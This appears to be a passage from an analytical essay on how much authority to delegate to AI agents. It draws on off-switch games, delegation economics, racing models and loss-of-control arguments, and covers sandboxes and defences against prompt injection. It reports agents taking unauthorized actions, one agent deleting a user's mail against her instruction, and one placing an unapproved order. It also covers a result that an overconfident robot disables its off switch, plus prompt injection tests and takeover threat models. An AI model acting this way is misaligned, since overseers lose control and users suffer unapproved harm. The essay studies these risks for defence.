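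Suppose the purchasing assistant wants to accept an offer that has a 90% chance of being good, which would gain the company 10, and a 10% chance of being bad, which would lose it 50. Accepting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the manager can tell good offers from bad ones, asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she accepts only the good ones. An assistant that cares about the company's interests therefore gains 5 by asking, but it would gain nothing if it were certain that the offer was good.

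The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They model an imperfect human who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β at 10, the manager would allow 73% of the good offers and less than 1% of the bad ones, and asking her would be worth about 6.5. With β at 50, she would allow 55% of the good offers and 27% of the bad ones, and asking would be worth only 3.6, so the assistant would serve her better by accepting offers without asking.

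Careless review can therefore weaken a well-meaning agent's reason to submit to it, as well as letting mistakes through. The human in this model, though, knows what is at stake and rarely gets the important cases wrong, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, apparently without reading them. A reviewer who approves nearly everything seldom blocks a good action, so the agent loses little except time by asking her. The basic model does not account for that time.

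The theory assumes too that the human knows at least as much as the agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version its code will run on. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Older code | Newer code |
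|---|---|---|
| Older system | +3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations of code and system version are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the older system, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on the newer one, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. Older code at worst fails harmlessly, so the assistant can run it without asking and ask only about newer code, which raises the average to 1.75. The best assistant for a perfectly rational user therefore sometimes acts without her approval, because it has information she lacks.

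An assistant with access to eleven years of mail knows many things that its user does not. If the user could see everything the assistant sees, the assistant could always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user a little more information, or the assistant less, can make an optimal assistant defer less often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If its designers make it less certain than the evidence warrants, it defers more readily but achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. This is a formal version of the trade-off between usefulness and control, but the trade-off begins only once the agent's uncertainty is accurate. An overconfident agent could become both more useful and easier to correct if its designers made it less certain. *The AI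 off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also supports avoiding overconfidence, with a proof that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

### When a check is worth its cost

The offer from the supplier also shows how much a poor check is worth. Suppose a reviewer never blocks a good offer but catches only some of the bad ones. Her review is worth 9 − 5 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of bad offers that she catches. The rates from Anthropic's experiment give these results:

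| Check | Share caught | Average value per offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Reviewer like the testers | 13.6% | 4.68 |
| Automated check | 89% | 8.45 |
| Perfect check | 100% | 9 |

The weak reviewer adds 0.68 per offer, before subtracting the cost of her time. If she also blocks good offers, she loses 9 times the share of good offers she blocks, so refusing one good offer in thirteen would cancel the benefit. The automated check adds 4.45, so it could block more good offers before its benefit disappeared. The two catch rates come from coding and may not be the same for purchasing, but the comparison holds for any two checks that differ this much.

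More generally, a check is worth doing when the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the good actions it blocks plus the value of the reviewer's time. The harm prevented is the chance that an action is bad, times the loss it would cause, times the share of bad actions caught. If only one offer in a thousand were bad, with the same loss of 50, even a perfect reviewer would prevent just 0.05 of harm per offer, and the manager would do better to spend her 15 seconds elsewhere. People therefore have less reason to review a reliable agent, and those who skip prompts for routine commands are often making a reasonable choice.

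Reviewing more actions can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every danger in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until only 20% remains. The test set contained 125 actions, many chosen to be difficult. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent and the rest ran unchecked.

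This result depends on Turan's assumption about how people tire, and the simulation involved no human reviewers. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, which supports the assumption that reviewers decline. But they caught only about 17% even at the start, less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when exhausted. Fewer prompts would help such testers only if they also started reading them. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the system referred only 26%, the same attack failed.

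Selective review would also solve the manager's time problem. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its customers' data were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 600 actions would include about five that she could not undo. She could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes, instead of two and a half hours. Her assistant deals with other companies all day, so its share of irreversible actions would probably be higher. She would also need a system to pick out the right actions, and she would have no chance to catch any that it missed.

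Rare disasters are different because their size can outweigh everything else. Suppose a bad offer costs the company 5,000 instead of 50, perhaps because it commits the company to steel it cannot pay for. Accepting offers unchecked is now worth 9 − 500 = −491 on average. The weak reviewer raises this to about −423, which is still far worse than the 0 from not letting the assistant accept offers at all. Even the automated check leaves an average loss of 46. Giving the assistant this power is better than withholding it only if a check catches more than 98.2% of the bad offers.

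## Why more access and autonomy keep being granted

A manager who calculates that unchecked orders would lose money on average has good reason to forbid them. Companies have still given agents more data and more connections, and let them run unattended for longer. Some of their reasons would apply even without competitors, because every employer has to decide how much to leave to its workers.

### A manager and her buyer

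*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board often approves whatever the executives propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she might pick something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss still has the right to decide.

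Suppose the purchasing manager employs a human buyer, and both can investigate possible deals. The manager has probability *m* of learning what every deal is worth, and the buyer has probability *a*. Anyone who learns nothing makes no deal, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The manager's favourite deal is worth *B* to her. The buyer's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. For example, he might prefer a supplier who is pleasant to deal with.

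If the manager keeps formal authority, her payoff is

*mB* + (1 − *m*)*a*α*B* − the cost of her investigation.

She picks her own favourite when she is informed and approves his when only he is. If she delegates formal authority to him, her payoff is

*a*α*B* + (1 − *a*)*mB* − the cost of her investigation.

Now his favourite is chosen whenever he is informed, and hers only when he has found nothing. Who has authority matters only when both are informed and they disagree, so if both investigate as hard as before, delegating lowers her expected payoff by *ma*(1 − α)*B*.

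But the buyer will investigate harder if the manager cannot overrule him. Let *b* be what he gains personally from his favourite deal. If she can overrule him, finding that deal helps him only when she is uninformed, so his reward for extra effort is proportional to (1 − *m*)*b*, which shrinks as she supervises him more closely. If she cannot overrule him, his reward is larger.

Suppose the best deal is worth 100 to the manager, the buyer's favourite is worth 80 to her, and she is informed half the time. If she keeps authority, he is informed 40% of the time, so her payoff, ignoring the value of her own time, is 50 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 = 66. If she delegated and he worked no harder, it would fall by 4 to 62, because she would have less control. If delegation led him to work harder and be informed 80% of the time, the extra effort would add 12, bringing her payoff to 74.

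Aghion and Tirole's result that supervision discourages effort applies to work in which nobody yet knows the right answer and the boss wants someone else to look for it. They contrast this with monitoring for embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour.

They expect bosses to delegate a decision when it matters little to the boss or when the boss trusts the subordinate to make it. In their account, companies often leave purchasing to individual divisions but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because mistakes in those two areas affect the whole firm.

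### The same choice with an AI agent

A manager does not have to motivate an AI assistant, because the assistant has no career to advance and its owner pays for its effort directly by buying computing time. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up formal authority, to motivate the subordinate, therefore mostly does not apply.

Suppose the assistant is informed 80% of the time whether or not she can overrule it, and the other numbers stay the same. Keeping formal authority is then worth 82 to her and delegating it is worth 74, so she loses 8 by delegating and gets no extra initiative in return.

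Other parts of the model still apply. The assistant may know more than she does, its choices may differ from hers, and investigating still takes her attention. If she keeps formal authority but never investigates, she gets 64, so investigating is worth 18 to her. If the effort outweighs that gain, she does better to approve everything. The better the assistant, the less she gains by investigating, and the sooner approving everything becomes the better choice. If the assistant were informed 95% of the time and its choices were worth 95 to her, investigating half the time would add less than 5, and she could keep all her formal authority while real authority passed to the assistant.

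Urgency has the same effect. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with a deadline, the boss investigates for less time when a product will soon be obsolete, and if she trusts her subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. Similarly, a manager has little time to study a steel offer that expires at midnight. She can also let the assistant start without approval and stop it later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because stopping also causes a loss, she does so only when the loss from continuing would be large. This doesn't protect her if nobody can cancel the order.

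Aghion and Tirole also show that a firm may do best to give a boss more subordinates than she can supervise, because her lack of time assures them that she will not interfere. In their model, only the fixed cost of each subordinate keeps a boss from wanting an unlimited number. AI agents do not need to be assured that no one will interfere, but they cost much less to add than people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four sessions of Claude Code at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes.

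The reported gains are substantial. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, says that among its business customers, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes, than those who don't. This was not an experiment, and more productive programmers may have been more likely to choose auto mode. The count also doesn't measure how useful the changes are.

Even so, a gain of that size can hide a considerable risk. If a team's code is worth $1 million a year, 25% more of it is worth $250,000. An additional one-in-40 chance each year of losing $10 million would cancel that gain. Everyone would notice the extra output within weeks, but more than half of such teams would go 25 years without the loss, so a company that judged by experience would probably conclude that the wider permission had been a success. This problem arises with permissions that add risk. It does not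 count against auto mode, since Anthropic found fewer seriously harmful actions in auto mode than under manual approval.

The person who grants a permission may also not bear the risk. An engineer who switches off approval prompts saves her own time, but her employer would bear the loss if a database were destroyed. At Nuro, engineers hated approving prompts one by one, while the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip the checks altogether.

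Some users never choose how much autonomy to grant. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen something else. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on several plans. In Aghion and Tirole's model the boss weighs up how much to delegate, but when a supplier changes a default, an agent can gain autonomy without its user making that decision.

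### Rivals who skimp on safety

Competition can make a company accept risks that it would avoid on its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

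A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so it gains *se*ε/μ. With *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to its risk of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of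 teams and with enmity. It falls as μ grows, because cutting safety helps a team less when capability matters more to who wins.

The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
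| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by cutting safety, so it cuts deeply. When every team's capability is public, the leader is less careful the closer its nearest rival is.

More teams and more information can sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. At the lower enmity in the table, publishing everyone's capabilities is also safer than letting each team know only its own. Complete ignorance is impossible once developers have tested their own systems, so the comparison between private and public knowledge matters more in practice.

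A developer's decision to let its agents do research unattended fits this model fairly well, if unattended agents make the research faster and riskier. A manufacturer's decision to automate purchasing fits less well, because several manufacturers can prosper at once and a mistaken steel order mostly harms the company that placed it. The model also leaves out customers who avoid careless suppliers, regulators, and the chance for teams to learn from small accidents.

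One feature of the model does apply widely. A team that would lose everything in a disaster can still cut corners if losing to a rival would be nearly as bad. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that leading developers have publicly called the pace of AI too fast but say they cannot slow down by themselves. A company that slows down cannot make its rivals do the same. The paper says control "is not taken; it is given away", and recommends that identifiable people have defined authority over it.

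### The step from repeated chances to near-certainty

Stix and colleagues expect these pressures to override the limits they recommend. Even if companies are cautious at first, they think expected profits and strategic rivalry will lead companies to give AI systems more affordances and permissions and to use them in more sensitive settings. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause loss of control once something triggers it.

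Two kinds of malfunction could trigger loss of control. One is misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended. The other, "pure malfunction", is any other failure. Their example is a username that made early GPT models respond as if asked about the word "distribute". They argue that developers might solve misalignment, but nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. Each change to a system or its surroundings creates a new risk, so every deployment is "a roll of the dice". They conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

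Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and "eventually" depends heavily on them. Suppose the chance of losing control in the first year is 1%. What happens after that depends on how the yearly risk changes:

| Risk in later years | Total after 50 years | Total with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39.5% | Certain |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 4.4% | Certain |
| Halves every year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |

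The first row supports their conclusion, although even there a loss of control within 50 years is less likely than not. In the second row, eventual disaster is certain, but the risk within anyone's lifetime is small. In the third, the risk is taken every year forever, yet the total risk never reaches 2%. If the yearly risk doubled each year instead, the total would reach 82% after seven years. Repetition therefore leads to near-certainty only if the yearly risk stays high enough.

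The total risk also depends on why the yearly risk is 1%. There might be a 10% chance that a widely used design has a hidden flaw that gives it a 10% chance of failing each year. If a design without the flaw never fails, the first-year risk is still 1%, but the total risk cannot exceed 10%. Stix and colleagues stress pure malfunctions because they make it hard to claim that a sound design would never fail. However, most malfunctions are harmless. A strange answer about the word "distribute", for example, does not give an AI system control over anything.

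The argument depends heavily on its definition of the state of vulnerability, in which the conditions for disaster are already in place and only a malfunction is missing. Under that definition, disaster follows almost automatically if the right kind of malfunction occurs. Whether companies would create those conditions is an open question. A coding agent that works until 5 a.m. is evidence that they grant more autonomy, but it is far from a system that could cause damage on a national scale after a single fault.

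Stix and colleagues do allow that threat modelling, testing, monitoring and emergency plans could indefinitely keep a vulnerable society from losing control. They call this suspension. These measures would have to lower the yearly risk in the table faster than new capabilities and permissions raise it. A good record so far would be weak evidence that they were succeeding. *Who Can Say No?* cites a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that preventing a critical incident today does not assure control of more capable systems later.

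### Planners, and loss of control without an escape

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a related argument. It concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. He expected strong incentives to build such systems because many valuable tasks call for planning, training methods may favour systems that plan, and planning may emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system. The first reason is close to Gwern's claim that agents outperform tools.

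Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones, for the period up to 2070:

| Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
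| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and it would rise only to about 10% if the first two conditions were certain. Most of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's figures is therefore about what happens after companies yield to the incentives, especially whether people can build safe versions and contain the failures of unsafe ones. The individual estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to several of them would change the product a great deal. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

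Unlike the arguments from Carlsmith and from Stix and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system escapes, rebels or malfunctions. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

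People could still influence these institutions through their votes and purchases, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken too. Changes in one area would also reinforce changes in others. For instance, companies that earned most of their money with few employees could use it to lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws could speed up the replacement of workers elsewhere.

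Ordinary delegation is enough to start this process. A purchasing manager might hand negotiation over to AI agents because it saves money, and her suppliers might hand over sales for the same reason. After ten years, the agents on both sides would be setting prices and terms that no employee could have worked out. Each company could still switch its agents off, but none would want to, because it would have no buyers left who know the market and its competitors would keep using their agents.

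*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same weakness in essential services. An organisation may still have the authority to shut down a system but no acceptable way to keep the service running without it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would have formal authority without real authority. Even a well-informed overseer might leave the system on if switching it off meant closing a hospital.

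*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because AI can make the systems people rely on harder to control. It recommends studying this in politics, law, state finances, markets and other areas. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain, so their degrees of severity do not cover it.

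A gradual process gives people time to notice and respond, which a sudden escape would not. Voters can change tax law, and a company can keep a few human buyers' skills current. People already depend on electricity grids and financial markets that hardly anyone fully understands, and few would say they have lost control of their societies as a result. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that people will become less able to correct their institutions as those institutions rely on them less. There is little direct historical evidence about this, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role at once. The argument identifies a plausible mechanism but gives little basis for estimating how likely it is or how fast it would work.

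### Reasons to keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, even with far more advanced AI. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting them each have their own speed limits, they argue, and the large economic effects will probably take decades.

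On this view the purchasing manager keeps her job, but instead of writing to suppliers she sets limits for agents, examines unusual deals and corrects mistakes. If the change takes decades, her company can also learn which limits it needs before it depends on agents for everything.

Companies have selfish reasons to set such limits. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, gives aviation and self-driving cars as examples. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually establish who was at fault, and the responsible company pays, so it has a financial reason to prevent crashes. Social media companies have had weaker incentives because the harm they do is harder to attribute. By the same reasoning, companies have more incentive to stop an agent from deleting its owner's database than from filling a stranger's wiki with messages, especially if nobody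 can tell whose agent it is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In their view, AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years ignore such bottlenecks, and so do critics who rely mainly on slowing AI development to keep society safe.

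They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. This gives companies another reason to keep people involved, because an agent that cannot yet do original research well is a poor choice to run a research department. That reason would no longer apply if the gap closed. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and they do not want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake. Their position is therefore compatible with giving agents much more autonomy.

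The companies Vorwerck interviewed in 2026 have kept the kinds of limits this view predicts. At Nuro, engineers' settings block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him, he checks each review before it goes out. Before auto mode existed, he built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

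At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action himself. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Gusto also routes its agents' connections to other software through a gateway that restricts what the agents can do. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Garner uses Claude Code across all 550 employees and records what the agents do.

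These limits fit Aghion and Tirole's prediction that bosses keep authority over the decisions that matter most to them. But Anthropic published the interviews to promote auto mode, and companies that had abandoned it were unlikely to appear in them. The interviews also describe companies that restrict certain actions while letting agents work longer without interruption. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. In a clearer case of withdrawal, operators removed an agent's email access, but only after it had placed a catering order nobody had approved.

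Auto mode can reduce an agent's freedom when the alternative is no checks at all. Gusto adopted it partly because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. A company that offered only constant prompts might have had less control in practice, because more of its staff would have switched the prompts off.

Suppliers compete on safety as well as speed. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The testers used their own browser connection instead of the companies' products, so the figures do not measure the full protection customers get, and OpenAI has since released a new version. In Armstrong and colleagues' model,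 precautions can only slow a team down, but Anthropic evidently thought they would also help attract customers.

This works best for harms that customers suffer themselves and can measure. A buyer has less reason to pay to protect the volunteers who maintain someone else's software, and no reason to worry that her own delegation to AI slightly weakens workers' position in general. The normal-technology argument is therefore strong against the idea that companies will carelessly hand over their own live systems, but weaker against concerns about harms to outsiders and gradual disempowerment.

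Slow adoption offers only partial reassurance. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for smaller customers in August, it let administrators at large companies choose whether to enable it, so that they had time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for them too within about a month. Coding is an unusually favourable case because its mistakes are easier to undo, and purchasing or medicine may change much more slowly. But the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow down whole industries, whereas a software update can change permissions.

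*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes what the normal-technology view shares with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Both sides would keep AI systems from autonomously controlling critical systems, the most dangerous kind of access. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. But they doubt that companies and governments will hold back in less extreme cases once rivals stop doing so. A customer's refusal to let Claude send emails and an engineer's care with live systems don't show whether that doubt is justified, because neither person was giving up much to a competitor.

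## Limiting access while keeping a system useful

A company can keep a limit on its agents more easily if the limit makes them only slightly less useful, and how much usefulness they lose depends partly on design. A graph could show every possible purchasing assistant, with the work it completes on the horizontal axis and the control its manager keeps on the vertical axis. The designs that no other design beats on both measures form a downward-sloping line, which economists call a frontier. If a manager's assistant lies below the line, a better design can give her more control without losing any work. If it lies on the line, she can gain control only by giving up work, unless somebody invents a design that moves the line outwards.

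### How far today's agents are from the frontier

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. In one task, the agent could consult a programming forum but was not authorised to post there under its user's name. The agents could complete every task without overstepping, and nothing in the test environment blocked the unauthorised action. Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

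The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so this is not the rate for everyday work. The count also misses any unauthorised actions that the researchers had not specified for each task. *SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar rate of 19.51% on harmless requests, but it too used scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour.

Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the share of tasks completed was not correlated with how often the agent overstepped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of tasks. At high effort in the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. Switching from GLM to GPT would have cut overstepping by more than half with almost no loss of completed work, so the GLM agent was far from the best available trade-off between usefulness and control.

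The harness can make an even larger difference. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. With Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code did something unauthorised in 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 1.1%. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate of the four products, at 74.8%, against 69.9% for Claude Code. That lead may not be real, because the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The completion rate also excludes the time a user spends answering questions.

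In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, because cautious agents may ask more often. Even if it did, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven. The simulated user answered at once and refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. More reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

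### Written rules and technical limits

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an AI agent from deleting her email. In February 2026 she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. She could not halt the deletions from her phone, so she ran to her computer to stop them.

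Yue's rule was one sentence in a large amount of text. If the agent's account had allowed it to read mail but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted anything even if it lost that sentence. A technical limit works even when the model loses, misinterprets or fails to follow the rule. In this case the limit would not have made the agent less useful, because Yue had asked only for suggestions.

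Written rules still help. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a passage stating what the user permitted. The passage reduced the rate at which GLM-4.6 overstepped from 17.1% to zero, and Sonnet 4.6's rate from 15.8% to 3.9%. But in a larger and more varied set of scenarios, the same kind of passage changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Writing down the limits is therefore worth the minute it takes, but users should not rely on it to prevent serious harm.

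Other people's instructions can also weaken a written rule. Many agents load skills, which are reusable instruction files for particular kinds of work. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. About one in seventeen, or 88,000, contained a line that loosens human control, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking the user. The true number is probably higher, because the software that classified the skills missed more of these lines than it wrongly flagged. In a sample that Sanko labelled or reviewed by hand, 70.1% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally.

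Most of these lines look like conveniences rather than attacks, and lines that tighten control were 2.7 times as common. Sanko and Tian measured what the files contain, not whether agents obey them. But if an agent asks for approval only because of an instruction, another instruction can cancel that requirement. If the harness enforces the check instead, the check doesn't depend on which instructions the agent reads last.

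Much of this loosening would be easy to fix. Sanko and Tian suggest adding conditions, such as letting an agent skip confirmation only in automated tests, which would keep most of the convenience. Just 960 distinct lines account for half of all the loosening lines in circulation, and people who adapt a skill rarely change its instructions about oversight. A few skill authors could therefore correct a large share of the problem by editing the original files.

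### Less access, chosen for the task

Least privilege is the security principle of giving a system only the access its task needs. Anthropic applies it to files in Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users can let the agent only read a folder's files, read and change them, or read and change them but not delete any. The company also says that an agent that can only read a database suits far more uses than one that can also write to it.

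The first restrictions often reduce a system's usefulness only slightly. Suppose the manufacturer places 100 orders a month, 80 of them below $1,000 and the rest up to $50,000. If the assistant's payment card has a $1,000 limit per order, the assistant can still place 80 orders alone, but the most it can lose on one order falls from $50,000 to $1,000. Lowering the limit to $100 would reduce that loss by only another $900 and could stop most of the assistant's work. Small losses add up, so the card should also have a monthly limit.

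Least privilege requires someone to know in advance what a task will need. The assistant with the $1,000 card cannot buy an obvious bargain at $1,200. A permission may also allow more than the person granting it realises. Anthropic concluded from a security flaw in Cowork that approving a web service means approving everything an agent can do through it, not just the function the administrator had in mind.

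*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes that defence and intelligence agencies use a system's measured errors to decide what to restrict. An agency first tests the system on questions that resemble its real work. It then works out which affordances and permissions would let the system do harm by acting on its wrong answers, and restricts those while leaving the system able to act on its correct ones.

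If tests showed that the purchasing assistant confused kilograms with tonnes, the manager could limit the quantity in each order. The method would help less if it chose unreliable suppliers, because the assistant needs the same permission to place a good order as a bad one. The method also cannot reveal errors that the test questions do not trigger. The paper illustrates the method with a single question about classifying secret documents, which does not show how much harm it would prevent.

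### Sandboxes in products

A sandbox restricts everything an agent runs. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced one for Claude Code. The operating system confines the agent to chosen folders and approved network addresses. The agent can work within those limits without asking, and the user decides whether it may go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%.

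With the same reduction, the purchasing assistant's 600 actions an hour would produce 96 prompts, which the manager could review in 24 minutes instead of two and a half hours. The sandbox would also give her a firmer limit than she had before, so relying on prompts alone was well below the frontier. However, the 84% figure measures only the drop in interruptions and doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

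Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. After agents misused the internet access in its cyber tests, AISI paused the riskiest tests while it tightened that access and added live monitoring. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't resume most testing until about the start of October.

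Stronger isolation limits what an agent can reach, but it can also reduce oversight. Anthropic's Cowork agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user shares with it. Customers' security teams then found that their monitoring software could not track what the agent did there. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

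A sandbox is most useful when the work can stay inside it. For example, a coding agent can write and test a program there, and a person can inspect the result before anyone uses it. A sandbox is less useful for a task like ordering steel, because the order has no effect until it leaves the sandbox.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design for resisting prompt injection, gives two language models separate jobs. If the manager asks for a summary of this week's steel quotes, the first model receives only her request and writes a short program to find the quotes, summarise them and send her the summary. The second model, which has no tools, reads the quotes and writes the summary. The program sends the summary without showing it to the first model, so text planted in a quote can spoil the summary but cannot add a step to the program. Another layer of software tracks where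 each piece of data came from and checks every action against security rules.

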